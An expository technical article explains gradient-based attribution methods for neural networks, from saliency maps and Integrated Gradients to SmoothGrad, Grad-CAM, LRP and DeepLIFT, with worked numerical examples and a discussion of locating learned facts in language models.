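# Gradient-based attribution in neural networks and its use in finding learned facts

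## What an attribution measures

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. Each method takes a single output, such as an image classifier's score for the class "dog", and uses derivatives to give every input feature a number for its contribution to that output. The features may be pixels or words. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers. Researchers have since applied the same calculation to language models, where it scores internal parts of the network as well as inputs. Some use it to look for the parts behind a learned fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

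*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) lists attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as terms that the literature uses synonymously for these scores. The terms often refer to different quantities, and understanding how they differ requires some idea of what the network computes.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of $m$ layers as

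$$f(x) = W^{m}\,\phi\big(W^{m-1}\,\phi(\dots\phi(W^{1}x + b^{1})\dots) + b^{m-1}\big) + b^{m}$$

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W^1$, adds a list of constants $b^1$ called biases, and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function $\phi$. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. The weights and biases are fixed after training, while the activations, which are the numbers each layer outputs, depend on the input.

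A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. An attribution explains a single number, the target output, which someone has to choose. In classification, the target is usually the output for the correct class, but it can also be the difference between two logits, and the choice affects the explanation. For example, if fur raises the logits for "dog" and "wolf" by the same amount, it contributes to the dog logit but not to the difference between the two.

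For a chosen target output, the method returns one signed number per input feature. For an image, these numbers have the same layout as the pixels, and people usually display them as a heatmap. Red marks features that raise the target output, and blue marks features that lower it.

### Derivatives and the backward pass

The derivative of the target output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the features. Estimating it by changing each feature slightly in turn would take a separate run of the network for each one, and a small colour image has over 100,000 features.

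Backpropagation avoids this. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the example $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. A forward pass computes and stores the logarithm (0.693), the product (10) and the sine (−0.959), which give $y = 11.652$. A backward pass then starts from the output and applies the chain rule one operation at a time. Since $x_2$ affects $y$ through both the product and the sine, its derivative is the sum of two terms, $x_1 = 2$ from the product and $-\cos 5$, about −0.284, from the sine. The total is about 1.716. The same pass gives the derivative for $x_1$, which is $1/2 + 5 = 5.5$.

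One backward pass computes the whole gradient of a single output, however many inputs there are. Computing the gradient this way typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function. In the survey's timings for a function of 50 variables, this method took about twice as long as evaluating the function, while nudging the inputs took almost 29 times as long. The backward pass requires extra memory because the forward pass has to keep its intermediate results.

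The backward pass must compute the derivatives of the output with respect to the internal activations before it can reach the inputs. These derivatives therefore take almost no extra computation, which is why the method extends so easily from pixels to the inside of a language model.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. From there on, every token position has a running vector of its own, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),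 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of two kinds of sublayer.

The attention sublayer, $\mathrm{Attn}$, consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another. Given the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", a head could move information from the position of "Ireland" to the position of "is", where the model produces the next token. The feed-forward sublayer, $\mathrm{MLP}$, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the sublayer's neurons. A feed-forward sublayer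 typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

Each head or neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can score, delete or replace that vector. The vector affects the logits both directly and through later layers, which take it as part of their input. A derivative from the backward pass includes all of these effects, but only for tiny changes to the vector.

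Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Here, a component is any internal part of a model that one can score or change, such as a head, a neuron or a learned feature.

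### Slope and contribution

An attribution score can measure either how the output would respond to a tiny change in a feature or how much the feature, at its current value, contributed to the output. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call the first a local attribution and the second a global attribution, and they use an example from finance to distinguish them.

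A linear model predicts the capital $C$ that two investments will yield after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10. They are the local attributions, and they hold whatever sums the investor has put in. Now suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, so that the final capital is 115,000 dollars. Multiplying each derivative by the sum invested gives the contributions. (The paper prints the second contribution as 1,000, a slip that does not fit its own total.)

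| | Sum invested | Local attribution | Contribution, compared with investing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investment | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| Second investment | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Local and global attributions rank the two investments in opposite order. The second investment has the larger local attribution, so it is the better place to put the next dollar. The first has the larger global attribution because it contributed more than nine tenths of the 115,000 dollars. Both rankings are correct, but they can't be used interchangeably. In image classification, local attributions are needed to find the smallest alteration of a picture that would change its label. Ancona and colleagues recommend global attributions for explaining a prediction.

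In work on language, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) calls the local quantity sensitivity and the global one saliency. For text, the feature is a token's embedding vector, so the gradient is also a vector. Its length measures how sensitive the model is to that token. Gradient × Input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding to estimate how much the token contributed. A model can be highly sensitive to changes at a position even if the token there made little difference.

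Papers use "saliency", "local" and "global" in different ways. The original saliency maps for image classifiers take the absolute value of the gradient, so they are local attributions, but Bastings and Filippova use "saliency" for global attributions. Much of the literature, including Nielsen and colleagues, calls an explanation "local" if it concerns a single prediction and "global" if it describes the model as a whole. Both columns of the investment table are local in that sense.

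### Compared with what?

The contributions in the table are relative to investing nothing. This reference point, the baseline, is the input or activation that represents a feature's absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as the answer to the question "compared to what?" The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose the investor would have put 95,000 dollars into the first investment anyway. Then only the remaining 5,000 dollars count, and they contribute 5,250. The second investment contributes 10,000, so it is ahead again, even though the derivatives are the same.

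Most networks have no baseline as natural as zero is for money, because a network needs a number for every input, and an input can't be removed without retraining the network. Missing pixels are usually set to zero, which often means black or grey. Ancona and colleagues defend zero because an all-zero input tends to produce outputs near zero, but they concede that the choice is still arbitrary. They also point out that any baseline is itself a possible input, so if the baseline is black, a pixel that really is black looks the same as a missing one. Other options are the average over the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred copy of the image. For text, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) lists an embedding of zeros, a padding token, and randomly sampled replacement tokens.

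Fixing the baseline does not determine the scores. Wang and colleagues observe that there is only one prediction but as many unknown scores as features, so infinitely many sets of scores add up to the right total. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, which gives one obvious way to divide the credit, but in a nonlinear network the slope changes between the baseline and the input, so a method needs a rule for handling this change. Integrated Gradients, for instance, averages the slope along a straight line between the two. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless its author also reports the baseline and the rule.

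### Interventions, facts and three separate questions

One way to test an attribution score is to make the change it refers to. An intervention sets a feature or component to a chosen value, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures how the target output changes. Interventions can be made on the input, such as covering part of an image with a grey square, or inside the network, as in activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from a different prompt.

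The results of such interventions apply to the network and may not hold in the world it models. For example, if a network scores loan applicants, one can change the income entry and leave the savings entry alone, but a real rise in income would probably change both. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world, which would require assumptions about how the data were generated that authors rarely state. Within the network, the effect of a change is at least well defined, because the experimenter controls every number, but it can still mislead. Bastings and Filippova note that the output may drop because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because an important feature was removed.

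In this field, a fact is a subject, a relation and an object, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin. The usual test comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which turned such triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked how highly a model ranked the right word against other candidates. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) makes the criterion explicit by saying that a model "knows" a fact at rank 3 if the correct object is among its three most likely completions. This tests behaviour, so a model can pass wherever the fact is stored in its weights, whether in one place or many.

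Suppose an attribution method gives one feed-forward neuron a high score when a model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin". People have taken scores like this as evidence for three different things.

The most modest reading is that the score predicts the effect of an intervention. If a researcher set the neuron to its baseline value, the logit for "Dublin" would fall by roughly the amount of the score. Researchers can test this by running the model once more with the neuron changed. The prediction can fail because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while the intervention is large. The prediction also applies only to a particular intervention. Setting the neuron to zero may well have a different effect from setting it to the value it has on a prompt about France.

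The neuron influences the answer if changing the neuron changes the answer. This is a property of the model and does not depend on any attribution method. But a part of the model can influence the answer without having much to do with Ireland. Disabling a head that carries information from "Ireland" to the end of the prompt makes "Dublin" less likely, and so does disabling a neuron that responds to any question about capitals.

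Whether the neuron stores the fact depends on weights, because what the model has learned about Dublin must last from one run to the next, and activations do not. A high score for one activation on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the neuron stores the fact. Researchers who speak of knowledge neurons, meaning neurons that an attribution method selects as expressing a given fact, need further evidence, for example that the same neurons matter when the question is reworded and that altering their weights changes this fact without changing what the model has learned about other capitals. Barez and colleagues add two cautions. An analysis can find a real causal pathway, such as a feed-forward layer that retrieves knowledge about Paris, and miss others that do the same work. Correctly identifying a mechanism also does not guarantee that one can control the behaviour through it. If a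 model holds a fact in several places, intervening on any one of them may barely change the answer, and a part that does store the fact will then seem unimportant.

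## Attributing an output to the input with gradients

The simplest gradient-based attribution is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to a class. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so they used the derivatives at the given image $x$ instead. With $f$ for the target output, their saliency map gives pixel $i$ the score

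$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, each pixel's value in the map was the largest among the three colour channels. The target output was the logit, and one backward pass produced the whole map.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested its gradient maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, in which a program has to draw boxes around objects. The paper's network was trained only on image labels and failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner, which was also trained on boxes, failed on 29.9%. So the gradient carries information about where an object is.

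The absolute value discards the direction of the effect. This may matter little for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball, which may be dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one. Brightening its pixels would lower the score for "ball" in the first picture and raise it in the second. The sign is more useful in a set of handwritten digits that are always white.

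### Gradient × Input

Gradient × Input applies the calculation from the investment example to a network. It multiplies the slope by the feature's value, or by its difference from a baseline $x'$:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input takes one backward pass. A positive score means that moving the feature from its baseline to its actual value would raise the output if the slope at the input stayed constant along the way. The sign therefore depends on how the data are scaled. Ancona and colleagues scaled their handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1. With the usual baseline of zero, which is mid-grey on this scale, a background pixel gets a positive score whenever brightening it would lower the output.

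The products look sharper than raw gradients, which was the original reason for multiplying. But as Smilkov and colleagues point out, some of the sharpness comes from the image itself, since an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. When black is the baseline, black pixels count as missing and get a score of zero, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background.

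A more serious fault appears when the output stops responding to a feature that has already had its effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and the only input must be responsible. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0 and Gradient × Input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. This problem is called saturation, and image classifiers often have it too. As a picture brightens from black, the score for the correct class climbs early and levels off well before the picture reaches its normal brightness.

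### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled. A computer approximates the integral by computing the gradient at several points and averaging. For the one-ReLU network, dividing the line from 0 to 2 into four equal pieces and taking the midpoint of each gives:

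| $\alpha$ | $x$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 0 |

The average derivative is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. Gradient × Input is the same calculation using only the derivative at the far end of the line.

With many features, the attributions still add up to the change in the output. To see why, let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

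$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the attributions. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks, because the output is continuous and the kinks take up no volume in the space of inputs.

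The sign of a score shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output, on balance, along the line. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, which suggests that the network responds to the boundary. The scores can also expose faults. In a network that classifies questions by the kind of answer they need, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to discover that the architecture was not combining information about atoms and bonds properly.

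### The axioms and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because no experiment they could think of separated errors of the attribution method from quirks of the network or of the altered images. They treated two axioms as fundamental. The first, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradient × Input violates this axiom in the one-ReLU example, while any method that satisfies completeness also satisfies sensitivity. The second, implementation invariance, requires that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged. Derivatives satisfy this axiom, but LRP and DeepLIFT, which replace the derivative with other quantities, do not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution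 Method* (2023) explains that without implementation invariance, the scores may carry information about the architecture instead of the function.

Two more axioms require that a feature the function ignores gets a score of zero, and that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Methods that integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input satisfy all of these axioms and completeness, even if the path isn't straight. Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry axiom, which requires two features to get equal scores if they play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

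Averaging over several paths can guarantee it too, but may give a different result. Suppose a workshop can build $\min(x_1, x_2)$ bicycles from $x_1$ frames and $x_2$ pairs of wheels. It has one frame and three pairs of wheels, and the baseline is an empty workshop. Along the straight line, frames are always scarcer than wheels, so only adding frames increases the output, and Integrated Gradients gives the frame all the credit for the bicycle. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, adds the features one at a time and averages over every possible order. Whichever part comes second completes the bicycle, so the frame and wheels get half the credit each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is the amount of computation it needs, since a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and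 far too many possible orders to compute.

### How many steps are enough?

Each point on the line requires one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of its true value, but a highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so one can compare their total with this difference and use more points if the gap is too large.

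The four midpoints above gave an exact answer only because the function goes flat precisely halfway along the line. If the input is 3 instead of 2, the output still rises by 1, but the sums come out differently:

| Midpoints | Number where the derivative is 1 | Attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.125 | +0.125 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.938 | −0.063 |
| 32 | 11 | 1.031 | +0.031 |

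By the 5% standard, 32 points are enough here and 16 are not. The test is weaker with many features because it checks only the total, so an overestimate for one pixel can cancel an underestimate for another. It also doesn't help in choosing a baseline, since completeness holds for every baseline.

### Why the maps look noisy

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation, but its maps, like those from raw gradients, often contain scattered bright pixels with no obvious connection to the object. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel while moving from an image to a copy with too little added noise for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives swung sharply. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient jumps whenever the input crosses from one piece to the next.

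Depth can make gradients noisier. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that turn one number into another and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise. They explain this by counting the routes through the network that are active for both of two inputs. Typically each input activates half the ReLUs in a layer, and the two inputs share only half of those. Each further layer halves the overlap, so after $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input as in a transformer, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ if the layers are suitably normalized.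 The proof covers untrained networks with random weights, and they expect the effect to shrink as a network learns. The result gives a reason to expect noisy gradients in deep networks, but it doesn't show how much of the noise in a trained classifier comes from this effect.

### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one point is erratic, a local average may be more informative. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

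$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad takes $n$ backward passes, one for each noisy copy of the input. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies and found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best. They judged this by eye on 200 images because there was no correct map to compare with. The sign of a SmoothGrad value means the same as in the maps being averaged, so averaging absolute gradients gives a map without sign information.

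When the derivatives keep their signs, their average over noisy copies of the input is the gradient of the average output over those copies, so SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network. The attribution is still local. In the one-ReLU example at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 rarely moves the input onto the sloping part of the function, so the average derivative is only about 0.02. Averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies combines the two methods, but 25 copies with 50 points each take 1,250 backward passes.

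### Does the noise belong to the model or the method?

Smilkov and colleagues guessed that the fluctuations are meaningless, but they allowed that pixels scattered across the picture might be central to the network's decision. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) objected that researchers were building new methods on untested guesses like this one. It proposed that the network itself causes the noise, because irrelevant features pass through its ReLUs and give unimportant regions a nonzero gradient.

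Recent work puts the question in terms of frequency, meaning how rapidly something varies from one point to the next. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) takes the model's side. It proves that, for inputs such as images whose neighbouring pixels are correlated, a network that depends more on high-frequency information will also have a gradient with more high-frequency content. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025), on the other hand, proves that differentiation itself amplifies high frequencies, whereas adding noise and averaging suppresses them. A small example shows the effect:

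$$f(x) = \sin x + 0.01 \sin 100x, \qquad f'(x) = \cos x + \cos 100x$$

The second term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it contributes as much to the derivative as the first.

Training experiments support the view that the noise in attribution maps comes from the model, because they change the noise without changing the attribution method. Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps from networks trained on noisy images. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool them, often have sharper and sparser gradients, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026). Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, penalized differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels during training. The maps became smoother and the network performed better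 on noisy images. But its accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 93% to 85%, so at least some of the roughness that the penalty removed had been useful.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the matter as uncertain, but the two explanations are compatible. In the sine example, the ripple is a real part of the function, but the derivative makes it look a hundred times larger than its effect on the output. Someone searching for small changes that fool a network needs to see the ripple, but it is mostly a distraction when explaining why the network called a picture a dog. In that case, averaging it away is reasonable as long as the reader knows that the map describes a smoothed network.

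### Choosing a baseline

Smoothing doesn't remove the other arbitrary choice in Integrated Gradients, which is the baseline. In the example of the workshop with one frame and three pairs of wheels, the frame gets all the credit when the baseline is an empty workshop. If the baseline instead has one frame and no wheels, the frame count is the same in the baseline and the input, so the frame's attribution is zero and the wheels get all the credit.

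*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical version of the problem. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and its user chooses zero as the baseline for every feature. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, it would get an attribution of zero, although such a level would be fatal. For images, the article describes several replacements for a black baseline and a drawback of each. The image farthest from the original in pixel values hides no colour, but it contains much information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. A random image will match some pixels by chance and hide those.

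Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole output. They add that this isn't sufficient, because an adversarial image can score zero for "elephant" and still be full of structure that would affect the attributions. For text they use an embedding of zeros, which corresponds to no real word. They argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors.

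Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each sample uses one random baseline and one random point on the line to it, so $k$ samples take $k$ backward passes rather than $k$ full runs of Integrated Gradients. The attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines, but reaching that sum takes more samples than Integrated Gradients needs with a fixed baseline. A positive score means the feature raised the output relative to its values in the comparison set. If half the workshops in that set are empty and half have one frame, the frame and the wheels each get half the credit.

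Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 tests that use synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients in 17 of them, usually by a small margin. In one test, which keeps the features with the most positive scores and replaces the others with their means, the results were 3.73 for Expected Gradients, 3.67 for Integrated Gradients, 0.10 for plain gradients and 0.03 for random scores. On this evidence, measuring a feature's contribution instead of the slope matters far more than averaging over baselines. Averaging still requires someone to choose the distribution of baselines. Drawing them from the training data compares the input with typical examples instead of with nothing, which may or may not be what the user wants to know.

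### Other paths

Much of the later work changes the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) uses the network's gradients to order the pixel changes, starting with the least important pixels, to keep the path away from regions where the gradient is erratic. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also goes from coarse to fine, but decomposes the image mathematically and restores the dominant structures first. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) tries to reduce the dependence on a single baseline without the computation that Expected Gradients requires, by converting the sampling of baselines into a weighting of points on the path.

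Nearly all of these methods evaluate the network at images unlike those it was trained on, such as a half-faded photograph. Averaging doesn't avoid this because the network still processes one intermediate input at a time, as *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) observes. Manifold methods use a generative network to keep the intermediate images realistic. But in the version that *FRInGe* (2026) tested, both ends of the path were the generative network's reconstructions, so the path ended at only an approximation of the original picture.

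Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line and change how each step divides the credit. If the output changes by $\delta f$ during a step, feature $i$ receives the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is its derivative at that point and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. The shares add up to 1, so completeness survives. Across eleven image networks, Myana and colleagues report attributions about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input as those of the next-best method. On tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, the average advantage was only 0.44%.

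The formula explains part of the gap between those two figures. As $\tau$ grows, the shares approach equality, and a map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable but uninformative. Stability is therefore useful only if the ranking of the pixels stays informative, as it did at the temperature Myana and colleagues used. The method also lacks two properties of Integrated Gradients. A feature that the network ignores has a derivative of zero, but $\exp(0)$ is 1, so it still receives a share. Since no share is negative, every feature gets the same sign at each step, and the map no longer separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

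### Grad-CAM

Another way to avoid noisy pixels is to stop the backward pass before it reaches them. Image classifiers built from convolutional layers keep a rough spatial layout until late in the network. A late layer contains many feature maps, each a small grid that records where in the picture some pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the derivative of the class logit over all $Z$ positions in feature map $A^k$ to get a weight for that map, and then add up the weighted maps:

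$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_p\Big)$$

Computing a Grad-CAM map takes one partial backward pass. The ReLU removes negative values, which probably belong to other classes, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog, while maps from some pixel-level methods look nearly identical for both. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, however. For a common network the grid is 14 by 14, which is enough to find the cat but not to show that its stripes mattered. The scores also belong to positions in a late layer, and treating them as scores for the pixels underneath is an assumption.

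How well gradient attribution works depends heavily on the network and the images. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) ranked 11 methods on three image networks with six measures. On a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for everyday photographs and 7.78 for CT scans. SmoothGrad came first for eye images on that network, but last overall on a vision transformer.

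## Methods that replace the gradient at nonlinear steps

Integrated Gradients handles saturation by differentiating the network at many points along a path. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT need only one backward pass, because they change how that pass handles each nonlinear function. Both distribute the output score among the inputs, layer by layer, and their connection to gradients isn't obvious from their definitions.

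### Sharing out the score

LRP gives the output neuron a "relevance" equal to the target output and then moves this relevance down one layer at a time. Suppose neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$ from the activations $x_i$ below it and then applies a nonlinear function $\phi$. Each input receives part of the neuron's relevance $r_j$ in proportion to its contribution to $z_j$:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,r_j$$

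For example, if two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron with no bias, then $z_j = 4$. If the neuron's relevance is 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. This version is called ε-LRP after the small constant $\varepsilon$, which prevents division by zero. Nielsen and colleagues explain that a larger $\varepsilon$ absorbs relevance wherever the contributions are weak or contradictory, which makes the map sparser. Some relevance also goes to the biases, so the input scores may not add up to the output.

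DeepLIFT shares out a difference instead. It runs the network on the baseline $x'$ as well, records the value $z'_j$ at every neuron, and starts from $f(x) - f(x')$:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}(x_i - x'_i)}{z_j - z'_j}\,r_j$$

The biases cancel in the subtraction. This is DeepLIFT's original "Rescale" rule. A later variant treats positive and negative contributions separately.

### The chain rule with a different slope

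Ancona and colleagues showed that ordinary backpropagation can compute both methods after a single substitution. The derivative of the output with respect to a feature is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path adds the product of its weights and of the slopes $\phi'(z)$ at the nonlinear functions it passes through. The substitution leaves the weights alone and replaces each slope with a ratio:

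$$g_{\text{LRP}} = \frac{\phi(z)}{z}, \qquad g_{\text{DeepLIFT}} = \frac{\phi(z) - \phi(z')}{z - z'}$$

Multiplying the resulting "derivative" by $x_i$ gives ε-LRP, and multiplying it by $x_i - x'_i$ gives DeepLIFT. A programmer can implement either method in a few lines of code by overriding the derivative that the software uses for each nonlinear function.

The proof for ε-LRP works backward from the output and neglects $\varepsilon$. The output neuron has relevance $\phi(z)$, so input $i$ receives $\phi(z)\,w_i x_i / z$. Regrouping the terms gives $x_i \cdot w_i \cdot \phi(z)/z$, which is the input times a derivative with the new slope. Now assume that every neuron $j$ in some layer has relevance $x_j D_j$, where $D_j$ is the modified derivative of the output with respect to that neuron. Neuron $j$ passes $x_j D_j\, w_{ji}x_i/z_j$ to neuron $i$ below it. Since $x_j = \phi(z_j)$, the factor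 $x_j/z_j$ is again the new slope, and neuron $i$ receives a total of

$$x_i \sum_j D_j\, g_{\text{LRP}}(z_j)\, w_{ji}$$

The sum is the chain rule with $g_{\text{LRP}}$ in place of $\phi'$, so the pattern continues down to the input. The proof for DeepLIFT is shorter because its original definition already chains together a "multiplier" for each operation. This multiplier is the weight for a linear step and the ratio of differences above for a nonlinear step.

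For the one-ReLU network from the discussion of saturation, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, DeepLIFT avoids the zero attribution that Gradient × Input gives, but ε-LRP does not. Between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's ratio is therefore $(0 - 1)/(-1 - 1) = 0.5$, and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the same as from Integrated Gradients. For ε-LRP the ratio is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)/(-1) = 0$, so the attribution is 0.

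ε-LRP agrees with Gradient × Input in every network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. For a ReLU, $\phi(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Ancona and colleagues also proved that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero if the network has no biases and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin, as ReLU and tanh do. Every hidden neuron is then zero at the baseline, so the two methods use the same ratio. In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients from zero agrees as well, because scaling the input scales every $z$ by the same factor and doesn't change any ReLU's slope. All four methods agree in a linear model, which has no nonlinear steps. Nielsen and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as equivalent to Gradient × Input without stating such conditions, but the two methods give different values, 1 and 0, in the one-ReLU network,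 which has biases.

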